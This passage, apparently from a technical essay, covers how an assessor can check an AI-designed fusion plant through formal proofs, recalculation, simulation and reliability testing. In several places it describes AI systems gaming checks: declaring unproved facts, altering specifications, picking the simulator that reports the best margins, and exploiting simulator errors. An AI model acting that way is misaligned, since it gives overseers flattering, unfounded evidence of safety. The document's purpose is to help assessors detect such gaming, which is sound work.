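Suppose the AI adds a fourth fact from the pump maker's data sheet, that the pumps always deliver at least *L*. In logic, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false. The flow can never fall below *L* in this model, so the rule is true of every controller, even one whose program contains no shutdown order. The checker correctly accepts the proof. It would also accept a proof that the plant goes to full power when the flow falls below *L*.

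Such a proof is called vacuous. The problem is older than language models. *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces the term to work by Beer and colleagues in 2001 on specifications that pass because their condition never arises. The contradiction is easy to see in simple cases, and *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a theorem about a number that is both less than zero and greater than zero. It is harder to see if one half is on page 3 of the assumptions and the other is on page 300.

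Reading the formal statement may not reveal the problem either. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formal version of an entry in a mathematical handbook. It was judged faithful to the original, but two of its assumptions contradicted each other. The project now runs an automatic test that replaces the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder. If the proof still passes, the conclusion played no part in it. The test would catch the shutdown proof above.

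Vacuous rules are found in industrial software too, though perhaps not often. *ESBMC-PLC* (2026) checked 207 properties in a set of test programs of the kind that run factory machinery, and found that two were vacuous. One was very like the shutdown rule, in that it protected against a fault signal that could never occur in the program.

When a specification demands too much, the mistake usually comes to light because nobody can complete the proof. Buzzard shows a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that accidentally allows all the numbers to be zero, which makes it false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The brief dip in coolant flow was found in the same way. When a specification demands too little, the proof succeeds anyway, so an assessor has to look for the mistake.

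### How often accepted proofs establish little

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured this kind of gap in AI-written programs. They used Dafny, a programming language whose built-in checker compares a program with conditions its author has written (the specification). They distinguish three failures: the checker may reject the proof, it may accept a proof that doesn't refer to the specification, or the proof may use the specification properly but the specification doesn't capture what the user wanted.

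For the second failure, they re-created another team's method with Claude Opus 4.7 and made ten attempts at each of 164 simple programming tasks. The checker accepted 99.1% of the results, but only 1.9% of those had a proof tied to a condition in a separate specification. On two other sets of tasks, that share was 2.7% and 2.3%. Of the accepted results from the first set, 94.7% contained no condition on what the program should produce. For most of these programs, the checker had confirmed little more than that the program was well formed and would eventually stop.

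Those figures look worse than they are. The original method never asked the model for such conditions, and the count leaves out useful conditions written directly into the program. Most of the programs were also correct, with 92.6% of all attempts passing the basic tests. But an assessor who saw only "99.1% verified" would have thought the proofs showed that the programs were correct, when the proofs had hardly addressed correctness.

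To study the third failure, Vempaty and colleagues used their own system, which discards any proof that doesn't refer to the specification. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully proved programs (11.5%) on one set of tasks and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) on another failed tests that the system had not seen. Some of these failures could come from errors in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to the final programming language, and others from a weak specification. In one of their illustrations, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification only requires a result that is not negative. A program that always returns 0 would meet this specification, even when given 5, 3 and 7.

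More worryingly, of 1,316 programs in the second set that were proved and also passed the tests, only 535 passed a stricter set of checks that included whether the formal conditions matched the requirement. The proofs and tests gave no reason to suspect the other 781. These were small exercises, and the AI wrote the specifications as well as the proofs. Engineers would take more care over a shutdown rule, but they would also have far more to specify.

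### When the proof and the written argument differ

OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, came with a written argument and a proof in Lean. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the two do not correspond. An AI that has to translate a written proof into Lean succeeds as soon as Lean accepts the result, so it can prove the theorem in a different way.

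This doesn't affect the theorem, because any proof that Lean accepts is enough if the theorem is stated correctly in Lean. But the Lean proof doesn't support the written argument. That doesn't matter to a mathematician who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it can matter to an assessor, because engineers would use the AI's unchecked written argument to work out how the plant behaves in conditions the proof doesn't cover.

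Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no general method can resolve the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical prose, a problem they place far above Turing's halting problem in difficulty. The result concerns arbitrary texts, so it doesn't rule out five engineers agreeing on what one shutdown rule means after a week of work.

Sometimes the formal proof covers a different claim. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Buzzard reports that 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, and that in about 38 of these cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's lesser results. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and only supplied some code to go with the papers. A developer could just as honestly submit a fusion plant design "with formal proofs"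 that cover only the software in the cooling pumps.

Finding out what a proof covers can take a lot of work. Buzzard cites a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all. Stating "the fusion reaction stays stable" formally might also take thousands of lines, although the shutdown rule takes only one.

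### What can be wrong when the proof is right

The engineers may have chosen the wrong rule, and a proof doesn't cover hazards missing from their list. Even with a perfect proof that the garage generator in Wentworth's story never leaks radiation, someone could turn it into a bomb just as easily.

The model of the physics may be wrong. Suppose the 1.5 seconds in the third fact came from tests of new valves in a warm laboratory, and old valves in a cold building take 2.5. The proof is still valid, but the plant breaks the rule. Published sources can introduce the same kind of error. *The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) reports two problems found in its own formal proof. In one, the formal statement did not match the source. In the other, it matched perfectly, but the source was wrong. An AI that copies the strength of an alloy out of a handbook can make either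 mistake. (Catching such errors is the job of validation.)

The plant that people build may differ from the one in the proof. A technician might connect a flow sensor to the wrong pipe, or the operator might update the controller's software a month after approval. Ammann notes that anyone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe it applies to the system in question. Even if the program is the one in the proof, it runs on top of other software. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified file-compression program with unusual inputs and finding a bug in the Lean runtime, the supporting software the program needs to run.

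Last, the checker may accept something it should reject. Lean had such a bug in 2026. A proof's author can also get around a sound checker, because practical proof languages let people declare a fact instead of proving it. *TLA-Verus* (2026) explains that these declarations exist for facts about hardware and other things outside the program. But if an AI declares that the program is correct, the checker reports no errors. The project therefore compares each proof with the original task and rejects it if the AI has added any such declaration or altered the specification.

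Of these four, the checker is the easiest to deal with. Thousands of people use the same one, so its bugs have a good chance of being found, and the assessor can run the proof through a second checker by a different author. The specification and the physics are specific to the plant, and nobody else will have tested them.

### Whether proof can reach the physical plant

Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that people come to believe a theorem by reading, criticizing and using its proof, and that proofs about programs would never get this attention. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) list specification, regress and utility as fatal problems for automated proof. The regress is an old worry that the checker is itself a program, so it has to be verified too.

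People who work in the field make a milder version of the case. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, written for a company that sells verification, praise AI-written proofs as a way of finding bugs. But they say that a run done entirely by a language model doesn't yet establish that the code is correct, because a proof covers only its own formal model and specification. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the method but takes little comfort from hearing that a system is formally verified.

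This is much more true of a power plant than of software. A flawless proof that CERN's relief devices would cope with the "maximum credible incident" would not have helped in the 2008 accident. The objection is stronger still for a fusion reaction that no one has ever run, because its equations have been tested even less against experiment. The assessor doesn't know whether anyone can precisely model the reaction in this plant, although Tegmark and Omohundro write that people can do so for physical and even social systems.

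A proof can be worth having even if it doesn't cover the whole plant. ARIA (2026) describes formal methods as confining a system's behavior to its specification, which removes entire classes of weakness and lets defenders concentrate on what is left. Control software suits this well because a processor's manual defines what every instruction does, so the mathematical model used in the proof can be nearly exact. In a program run by the US defense research agency DARPA, verified software components held up against sustained attempts to hack real vehicles, including a helicopter with people aboard. These tests did not show that the helicopter was safe in other respects.

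Until recently such proofs took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports on a joint project with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Claude turned existing tests, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs, into proofs about every permitted input, and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs came to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). Claude worked on the compiled code, meaning the instructions a processor runs, so translating the program into those instructions could not introduce an error after the proof.

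The guarantee is narrower than a reader might expect from the number of lines. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that it covers 239 specified entry points to the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a model of one type of processor running Linux. Within those limits, the programs will finish without crashing, misusing memory or failing their built-in checks. A shutdown controller could meet that standard even if it never sent a shutdown order.

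A Google project went further by proving properties tied to the software's purpose. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the code of the messaging app Signal, such as that an outsider cannot learn the secret keys two people agree on. A computer checks the proofs, which run to about 6.5 million lines. They rest on about 26,000 lines of specification and processor description that people have to trust, and those are the lines a reviewer has to examine.

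How much proofs would help with the fusion plant depends on where its faults are. Suppose a fifth of the serious hidden faults in such designs are in the control software (an invented share), and proofs eliminate all of them. The assessor's probability that the design has a serious hidden fault would then fall from 5% to about 4%. This gain is modest, but it would be hard to get by testing the software, and the proofs would free the people who would have done that testing to check valves and coils.

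A proof is more useful if the designer arranges the plant around what people can prove. The shutdown controller is a simple guard of the kind Bloomfield and Rushby recommend around components nobody understands. Its proof depends on sensors, a short program and some valves, so it doesn't require an explanation of the fusion reaction. If most of the ways the reaction could go wrong first show up as a drop in coolant flow, with more than two seconds to spare, a proved guard protects against dangers that nobody has identified. But the guard is useless if the reaction can fail in half a second without affecting the flow. The assessor would need physical evidence to know which is true.

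### What to demand with the proof

An assessor who receives a machine-checked proof should ask the developer for several other things before giving it any weight:

- A specification that people wrote or approved, in ordinary language and in formal terms, before the AI began the proof. The assessor should compare it with the one in the finished proof, since an AI can make its task easier by changing the rule.
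- A list of everything the proof assumes, with the evidence for each item. "The valves close within 1.5 seconds" should come with test results from valves of the same type and age, in the cold as well as the heat.
- An example, within the model, of each rule's condition coming true. For the shutdown rule, this would be a simulated pump failure in which the flow drops below the limit and the plant then shuts down.
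- Proofs that fail when they should. Engineers can delete the shutdown order from the program, or lengthen the valve delay to three seconds, and run the checker again. If it still accepts the proof, the proof doesn't depend on the thing they changed.
- The complete files, so that the assessor's own staff can run them on their own computers with two different checkers. They should search the files for unproved steps and added assumptions, as the researchers behind *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (2026) do automatically before they accept a proof.
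- Evidence that the proof describes the machine on the site. For software, a digital fingerprint of the installed program should match that of the proved one. For wiring and valves, somebody has to go and look.
- The hazard list, marked to show which hazards each proof covers and which it leaves to other checks.

The developer should also agree to rerun the proof whenever anyone changes the controller, its sensors or the limit *L*. A computer can redo most of that work overnight, but someone will have to time any new valve.

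## Recalculating and simulating the design

The proof of the shutdown rule assumes that a plant run according to the rule won't damage its coils. To test that assumption, engineers must calculate how much current, heat and force each part will carry, and compare the results with what the part can withstand. The AI has presumably done these calculations already, but its figures are part of the assurance being checked, so the assessor's engineers should redo the calculations from the drawings.

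Some of the recalculation needs only a pocket calculator. Suppose one of the invented plant's coils has an inductance *L* of 2 henries and carries a current *I* of 50,000 amperes. It stores ½*LI*² = 2.5 billion joules, about as much as 600 kilograms of TNT. When the cooling stops, a switch sends the current through a resistor *R*, and the stored energy falls in proportion to e^(−2*Rt*/*L*). The specification requires the coil to lose 99% of its energy within thirty seconds, so *R* must be at least 0.154 ohms. At the start of the discharge, that resistor puts 50,000 × 0.154 = 7,700 volts across the coil. If the drawings specify insulation rated at 5,000 volts, the engineers have found a serious fault without knowing anything about the fusion reaction.

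A smaller resistor would lower the voltage, but the current would flow for longer, so any stretch of the coil that had lost its superconductivity would get hotter. Halving *R* would roughly double the heat released there. The assessor therefore needs a margin for each danger, calculated by dividing the part's rating by the load it will carry.

Most of the plant is too complicated for hand calculation, so the engineers will have to simulate it. They should choose the program themselves and prepare its inputs from the drawings and the suppliers' test certificates. An AI that chose the program may have tried several and reported the one with the best margins, and an AI that tuned the program's settings may have stopped when the answer looked good. If the AI trained against the program, its designs may depend on the program's errors. Outsiders can't always find out what a model trained on, so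 a regulator has reason to keep at least one simulator private.

### Solving the equations, and having the right ones

A simulation can be wrong because the program solves its equations inaccurately, or because the equations don't describe the real object. Engineers check for inaccurate solutions by running the program on problems with known answers, and by refining the mesh, the grid of small elements into which the program divides a part. If the answer keeps changing as the elements get smaller, it is not yet accurate.

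In a test described in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program that drew part of an aluminum wing spar, and conventional software then calculated the stresses in it. The highest relevant stress in the flange was 182.6 megapascals with a mesh of 12,152 elements and 246.5 with a mesh of 47,046. The metal yields at 469 megapascals, so even the higher figure was 53% of the limit. But Tan had required beforehand that the two figures agree to within 5%, and they differed by 26%, so the spar did not pass on stress and the question was left to an engineer's judgment. The spar did pass on buckling, where refining the mesh changed the result by only about 0.1%.

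Tan had expected a misleading stress peak where the spar is clamped, and the rule excluded that area. The peak that caused the problem was at the other end, where the load is applied. Tan recorded this as a gap in the rule and did not change the rule to get a pass.

The loss of Norway's Sleipner A gas platform in 1991 shows why this strictness matters. Its concrete base sank in a fjord during a test. The designers had used a poor mesh in their simulation, underestimated some shear stresses by about 47%, and made certain walls too thin. A more careful simulation after the accident predicted that the walls would fail at a depth of 62 meters, close to the actual depth of about 65 meters.

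Refining the mesh cannot show that the equations are right. A program might calculate a coil's temperature to six digits while assuming that the helium flows evenly through every channel. Only measurements from a real coil can validate that assumption, and measurements at 20,000 amperes are limited evidence of how the coil will behave at 50,000.

### Which check suits which piece of work

The wing spar was a test case for a more general scheme. Tan divides an engineering job into small units and decides for each one whether to use AI and what would justify accepting the result. The examples in the last column apply the scheme to the invented plant.

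| Type | Who or what does the work | Grounds for accepting the result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | AI | A deterministic program checks each output against an approved specification | Drawing pipe supports with set clearances |
| B | AI | A statistical test, calibrated on a sample with trusted verdicts, accepts outputs of a recurring kind | Summarizing thousands of weld inspections |
| C | AI drafts or advises | An authorized person decides and records why | Judging whether a simplified model of a coil is adequate |
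| D | Established software without AI | The software has a validation record for these conditions | Calculating stresses in a coil |
| E | Usually people, without AI | A record shows that no AI output contributed | Writing the first hazard list |

The types give different kinds of guarantee, and Tan does not rank them. Type C guarantees only that a responsible person made the decision, which may be wrong. Type B, like the tests with planted faults, needs many trials. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of accepted outputs are wrong takes 299 accepted outputs without an error, and showing that fewer than 0.1% are wrong takes 2,995. Type B therefore can't be used for a one-off question such as whether this plant is safe.

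The spar study had 17 units: one of type A, six of type D and ten of type C. The AI's drawing passed all 23 geometric checks at the first attempt. Tan had already tested the checking program on 32 cases, including deliberately altered drawings that it should reject. Tan also made all the human judgments, so the study shows that the scheme can be carried out but doesn't measure how well independent reviewers would do. The spar could also be unsound even if all 17 units were sound, because type D software can work correctly on a wrong number from an earlier step.

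### An AI-designed foundation for a wind turbine

*Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that designed something much larger, a floating steel foundation for a 20-megawatt offshore wind turbine.

A language model turned written requirements into a specification and then ran a series of conventional programs. CalculiX, a general-purpose structural solver, calculated the stresses in the material, while an algorithm removed steel from regions under little stress and added it to regions under high stress. The system scaled the layout up to 20 megawatts. A second algorithm then varied the diameters and wall thicknesses for up to 100 rounds to find the lightest version that met the limits. Zwind, a simulator that combines wind, waves, moorings and turbine controls, calculated the foundation's behavior in normal operation and in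 extreme seas. If a program crashed or a result broke a limit, the system made a correction and tried again.

The limits came from engineering codes. In operation, the platform was allowed to tilt by at most 5 degrees on average and 10 degrees at any moment. No member could carry more than its permitted load. The structure's natural frequency had to differ from the frequencies at which the turning rotor and passing blades would shake it, and the welds had to last 25 years with a safety factor of three.

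The researchers compared the AI's design with TuQiang, a 20-megawatt foundation that more than 200 researchers and engineers had developed over two years. The AI's design needed 255.5 tonnes of steel per megawatt, compared with TuQiang's 278, and its estimated cost was 18,197 yuan per kilowatt, compared with 19,800. Both savings are 8.1% and match to within a hundredth of a percentage point, which suggests that the cost estimate follows the weight of steel. TuQiang's chief scientist and the chief engineer of its foundation co-wrote the paper, so the team had good data on the human design, but the comparison is not independent.

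The system also gave each candidate a score out of 100 and stopped only when one reached 85. Capacity, steel and cost make up 70% of the score, and ease of construction and fatigue life make up the rest. The researchers sent their best candidate, which scored 91, to the China Classification Society, a body that certifies ships and offshore structures. Its experts asked three rounds of questions, and the team refined the design. The society then granted Approval in Principle, which confirms that a concept is feasible and meets the relevant rules.

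One approval is not enough to support Yu and colleagues' conclusion that the score faithfully predicts what a regulator would decide. The society never reviewed a low-scoring candidate or a deliberately faulty one, so nobody knows whether a bad design could also score 91. The same problem arises with a model that has only judged sound plants.

The researchers acknowledge that Approval in Principle does not replace approval of the detailed design, which human engineers still have to produce. Engineers also have to plan the welding, inspections and lifting, and oversee construction. Zwind cannot fully resolve breaking waves slamming into the hull, which takes tests in a wave basin or extremely expensive simulation. The researchers say only a full-scale prototype could support a claim that the foundation would survive a typhoon. A named engineer should also remain accountable for the design.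 The main results come from single simulator runs, and because the language model's choices vary, the researchers recommend repeating the whole process several times before any regulatory submission.

The method requires a reliable simulator, written performance limits and a set of existing designs for comparison. The fusion plant's coils might meet all three conditions, but its reaction meets none of them.

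### How an optimizer exploits a simulator

An algorithm that searches for the best simulated result will favor designs whose performance the simulator overestimates. Suppose 1,000 designs are equally strong, and the simulator's error for each is random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5%. On average, the design that looks best will appear about 16% stronger than it is. With a million designs, the gap is about 24%. A search for the lightest structure has a similar effect, because it removes material wherever the simulator underestimates the stress.

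Real errors are often much larger in unusual designs, and a search can find those too. In the early 1990s the computer-graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures that swam in simulated water. Some reached impossible speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts. The simulator advanced time in short steps using Euler's method, which assumes that nothing changes during a step, and for fast movements the errors added energy to the simulation. For a simple pendulum simulated with 63 steps per swing, Euler's method adds 1% to the energy at every step, or about 87% per swing. With twice as many steps, it still adds 37% per swing.

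Structural engineers found another case when they used algorithms to decide which squares of a grid to fill with material. The algorithms kept producing checkerboards, whose solid squares touch only at their corners. Alejandro Díaz and Ole Sigmund explained in 1995 that the simplest finite elements make this pattern look far stiffer than it is. The error is easiest to calculate for heat flow. If the empty squares conduct a thousandth as well as the solid ones, a program using these elements gives the checkerboard 50% of the solid material's conductivity. The exact answer is the square root of 1/1,000, or about 3%, so the program's figure is about 16 times too high. Yu and colleagues used a filter to suppress checkerboards, but engineers can only design such filters for errors they already know about.

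An honest AI that optimized the fusion plant in one simulator could produce the same kind of fault.

A second simulator exposes such a fault if it makes different errors. In the example with 1,000 designs, a second program with unrelated errors would on average show none of the false 16%. If the two programs' errors had a correlation of 0.8, it would still show about 13%. Two products from different companies may use the same kind of element, so the assessor has to ask how each one works.

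Gómez-Serrano, Liehr and Taylor (2026), in *Counterexamples to Grad's conjecture*, explain that the fusion simulators VMEC and DESC assume the magnetic field forms nested doughnut-shaped surfaces. PIES, HINT and SIESTA do not, so they can show where the surfaces break up into "islands" or chaotic regions, which can let heat escape. An AI could refine a plasma using only VMEC and never encounter an island, because VMEC cannot represent one. The assessor's engineers should therefore run the finished design in a program like HINT.

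They should also vary the inputs. They might move each coil by a few millimeters, reduce the coolant flow by 10%, and use the weakest steel the supplier is allowed to deliver, first separately and then together. The margins of a sound design should shrink gradually. If a 1% change halves a margin, either the design depends on a quirk of the simulator or the real plant would be just as sensitive. Both are reasons to reject the design, since nobody can build a plant that precisely.

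These checks lose their value if the developer feeds the results back to the AI and lets it revise the plant until the design passes in every program. The second simulator has then helped select the design, so it no longer tests it independently. The assessor can tell the developer that a coil overheats without handing over the program, and can keep another program in reserve to check the final version.

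Suppose a third of the serious hidden faults in designs like this one come from calculation errors, and recalculation finds all of them (both figures are invented). A clean result would then lower the assessor's estimated probability of a serious hidden fault from 5% to about 3.4%. Some of the remaining faults would involve physics that none of the programs include.

### What fusion calculations can establish

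This limit applies even to a conventional fusion design. *CFS Publishes Papers Validating Physics of ARC Fusion Power Plant* (Proctor, 2026) reported in June that Commonwealth Fusion Systems had published five peer-reviewed papers on the physics of its planned ARC plant. According to *Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will deliver electricity to grid* (Gibney, 2026), the company says the papers "confirm" that ARC will produce more electricity than it consumes if built as intended. Some researchers replied that validating those predictions would require results from an operating reactor, and that big engineering challenges remain. No team has yet built a reactor that produces energy continuously or with a surplus.

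ARC is a human-designed tokamak, a ring-shaped type of machine that laboratories have run for decades, while the invented plant doesn't have even that operating record.

AI has recently produced a real advance in the mathematics of magnetic confinement. In the simplest description of a plasma at rest, the magnetic force balances the pressure everywhere:

(∇ × **B**) × **B** = ∇*p*, with ∇ · **B** = 0

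Here **B** is the magnetic field and *p* the pressure. Physicists have long had exact solutions for plasmas that look the same all the way around the ring, as in an ideal tokamak. Stellarators, another type of fusion machine, use twisted fields without that symmetry. In 1967 Harold Grad conjectured that smooth solutions of this general kind exist only in certain symmetrical cases. In September 2026, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues used several AI models to help disprove the conjecture, with a machine-checked proof. Soon afterwards, Landreman (2026) published explicit formulas found with GPT-6 Astra Pro in *Analytic toroidal 3D MHD equilibria and steady Euler flows with invariant surfaces*.

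One of Landreman's solutions begins with a known symmetrical field. As a point moves along a field line, its coordinates obey three simple equations:

*x*″ = −*x*, *y*″ = −*y*, *z*″ = −4*z*

The two horizontal coordinates follow the same rule. Stretching the whole field by different factors along *x* and *y* therefore leaves the forces in balance, but the plasma no longer looks the same all the way around.

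These solutions kept a weaker symmetry, in which half a turn about a horizontal axis leaves the plasma's shape unchanged. In October, Issan, Citrin and colleagues removed this symmetry in *Analytic non-axisymmetric 3D MHD equilibria without stellarator symmetry* (2026). They gave a small team of Gemini 4 agents Landreman's paper and a list of the questions it left open, and the agents produced promising candidates within hours. For the stretched solution, making the upper and lower halves of the plasma differ before stretching it breaks the symmetry. The researchers rederived every step themselves. A November follow-up, *Non-axisymmetric MHD equilibria with an arbitrary number of field periods* (2026), also made with Gemini 4, extended the work to fields whose pattern repeats three or more times around the ring.

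The immediate use of these formulas is to test simulators. Programs such as VMEC need twice as many coefficients when the weaker symmetry is missing, and until now programmers had no explicit exact solutions for testing that case. For one of Landreman's plasmas, the ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure is 2/57, or 3.51%. Issan and colleagues' formula gives 4/89, or 4.49%, when their asymmetry parameter is 0.5. A program that returns 4.2% for the second case has either a bug or too coarse a mesh.

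Landreman finds it reassuring to know for certain that strongly asymmetric plasmas with perfect magnetic surfaces can exist in principle. But a plasma can be in balance and still be unstable, like a pencil standing on its tip, and the October paper does not examine whether a small disturbance would grow. Its equations treat the plasma as a perfect conductor at rest and leave out turbulence, heat loss and the fusion reaction itself. The paper also does not specify coils that could produce the field or walls that could survive next to it. A simulator could reproduce all of these solutions exactly and still be wrong about whether the invented plant's reaction stays stable at a terawatt.

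## Testing what has been built

A simulation contains only the physics that its programmers put into it. If a real coil overheats because of an effect that no program models, engineers will see it overheat on the test stand. They can run the test without knowing why the AI chose the coil's shape, as NASA's engineers did with their evolved antenna.

But a test result shows only that one object did one thing, under certain conditions, a certain number of times. To infer anything about how it will perform next time, engineers need some arithmetic and two assumptions about the tests.

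### How much a clean run shows

Let *p* be the chance that a discharge circuit fails when the controller calls on it. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find how large *p* could be before a clean run becomes surprising, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small. After *n* clean trials, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This means a circuit with a higher rate would have failed at least once in 95% or more of such runs of *n* trials. It does not mean the circuit has a 95% chance of being good, because that chance also depends on how likely the circuit was to be good before the tests.

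The 200 coil tests in the miniature safety case alternated between the two discharge circuits. Each circuit therefore had 100 clean trials, so its failure rate is below about 3%. Stronger claims need far more testing:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Clean testing needed | How long that takes |
|---|---|---|
| A circuit fails less than once in 100 discharges | 300 discharges | 12.5 days on one test stand, at one discharge an hour |
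| A circuit fails less than once in 10,000 discharges | 30,000 discharges | 3.4 years on one stand, or four months on ten |
| A system fails less than once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | About 340,000 years for one unit |
| The plant has less than a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing anyone outside the fence | 3 million plant-years | 3 million years for one plant |

A single failure raises the number of discharges needed from 30,000 to about 47,000, provided the engineers don't change the design. If they change it to fix the fault, the 47,000 figure no longer applies because they are testing a different circuit.

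The billion-hour figure comes from civil aviation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that it is not unreasonable. Even at one failure per billion hours, a critical system has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in thirty years across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, and each aircraft has many such systems.

### Why testing alone cannot support extreme claims

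A second paper from 1993, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, looked for ways to avoid such long tests and found none that worked. Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. One unit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 units running at once, testers would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

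Faster testing helps with systems that people use rarely. If a test takes a tenth of a second and the real system handles one input a month, testers need only 16 days. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so its tests can't run much faster than its normal operation. A neural network steering the fusion reaction would have the same problem. The discharge circuits might have to work only a few times a year, but testers would have to wait for a coil to recharge and cool between tests.

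Testers can also fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. Even on the generous assumption that the trend would continue, testers would have needed between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program, to find the last fault that had to be removed. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down so much because faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In some large software systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one.

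Testing backups separately doesn't show how often they fail together. If each of the two discharge circuits fails less than 3% of the time, multiplying the figures puts the joint failure rate below 0.09%. That calculation is valid only if the failures are independent, which nobody can confirm without testing for joint failures directly. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, joint failures would occur about once in 10 billion hours if failures were independent, but the true rate is once in 10 million. Engineers could test for a hundred years, most likely see no joint failure, and conclude that the backups were a thousand times more reliable than they are.

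Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how likely a system is to keep working when nothing is known about it except that it hasn't failed yet. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another *t* hours without one is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). A plant that has run for one year without a failure would have a 50% chance of completing a second, and about a 3% chance of completing thirty more. Similar reasoning applies to the designer's record. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, its chance of succeeding next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so three good designs from the AI would support 80% confidence in a fourth. That figure is generous, because it assumes that the fourth design resembles the other three.

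Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that the limit on what anyone can show before a system goes into use depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect. They were replying to people who had cited their earlier paper as if it set a fixed limit, which they say they never proposed. Cheap computers have since made it feasible to run a huge number of simulated tests on software. With so many tests, the main doubt is whether the test equipment works and can recognize a wrong answer.

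### Adding what the assessor already knows

No real assessor starts from complete ignorance. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, combine tests with earlier evidence in a simple formula. If *P* is the chance that a system has no relevant fault, and *q* is the chance that a faulty one fails on each use, then:

chance of surviving *n* uses = *P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

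The first term does not shrink however long people use the system. The assessor gave the fusion plant a 5% chance of having a serious hidden fault, so *P* is 95% and the plant has at least a 95% chance of never having an accident caused by one. Tests give information about the second term.

Rushby and colleagues think this explains how aircraft certification works in practice. Careful development and review justify a high *P*. Test flights, perhaps a thousand of them, then give enough confidence for the first six months of service, when only a few aircraft are flying. Experience from those six months gives confidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger.

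Nobody knows *q*, but assessors can avoid guessing it by stating only what they have evidence for and assuming the worst about everything else. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of someone who is 80% confident that a failure rate is below one in a thousand and claims nothing more.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, use this approach to calculate a "confidence horizon", which is how much future operation a clean record supports. Under their method, if *P* is 95%, a clean year at the fusion plant would support 99% confidence in about eight more months of safe operation, but 99.9% confidence in only about three more weeks. If earlier checks had already cut the chance of a serious fault from 5% to 0.5%, the same clean year would support 99.9% confidence for almost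 nine months. The confidence that a clean record supports therefore depends largely on the proofs and recalculations done before operation.

Such evidence can greatly reduce the test driving that self-driving cars need, but much would remain. To show with 95% confidence that a car kills no more people per mile than an average American driver, testers would need 275 million miles without a death. Strigini (2021) puts this at 100 cars driving day and night for twelve and a half years. Bishop and colleagues report that 69 million miles would be enough if the assessor were already 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than the average driver. Few assessors could justify that much confidence in advance.

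### Tests that do not resemble use

These calculations hold only if test conditions match those of real use. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, destroyed itself because of guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4. The new rocket gained horizontal speed faster, and the software could not handle the larger number.

A test can still be informative about untested conditions if people know how they relate to the tested ones. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 kilometers an hour. Newton's laws imply that it will also protect them at lower speeds. The paper argues that no such theory exists for neural networks, so passing a safety test says little about how a network will respond to the next question. An opaque plant falls between the car and the network. Heating rises with current,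 so a coil that stays cool at 50,000 amperes should stay cool at 20,000. But a coil might vibrate dangerously at 20,000 and not at 50,000, and an engineer who doesn't understand the design may not know which effects behave like heating.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, say earlier work showed that even small departures from independence between trials can significantly affect the conclusions. A thousand discharges on one coil on the same cool morning are in some ways closer to a single trial than to a thousand independent ones. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that if the prior evidence is weak and the trials may be related, a cautious assessor's confidence can fall as trials without a failure accumulate. The assessor has no evidence to rule out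 that the system is not quite good enough and the trials were too similar to show it.

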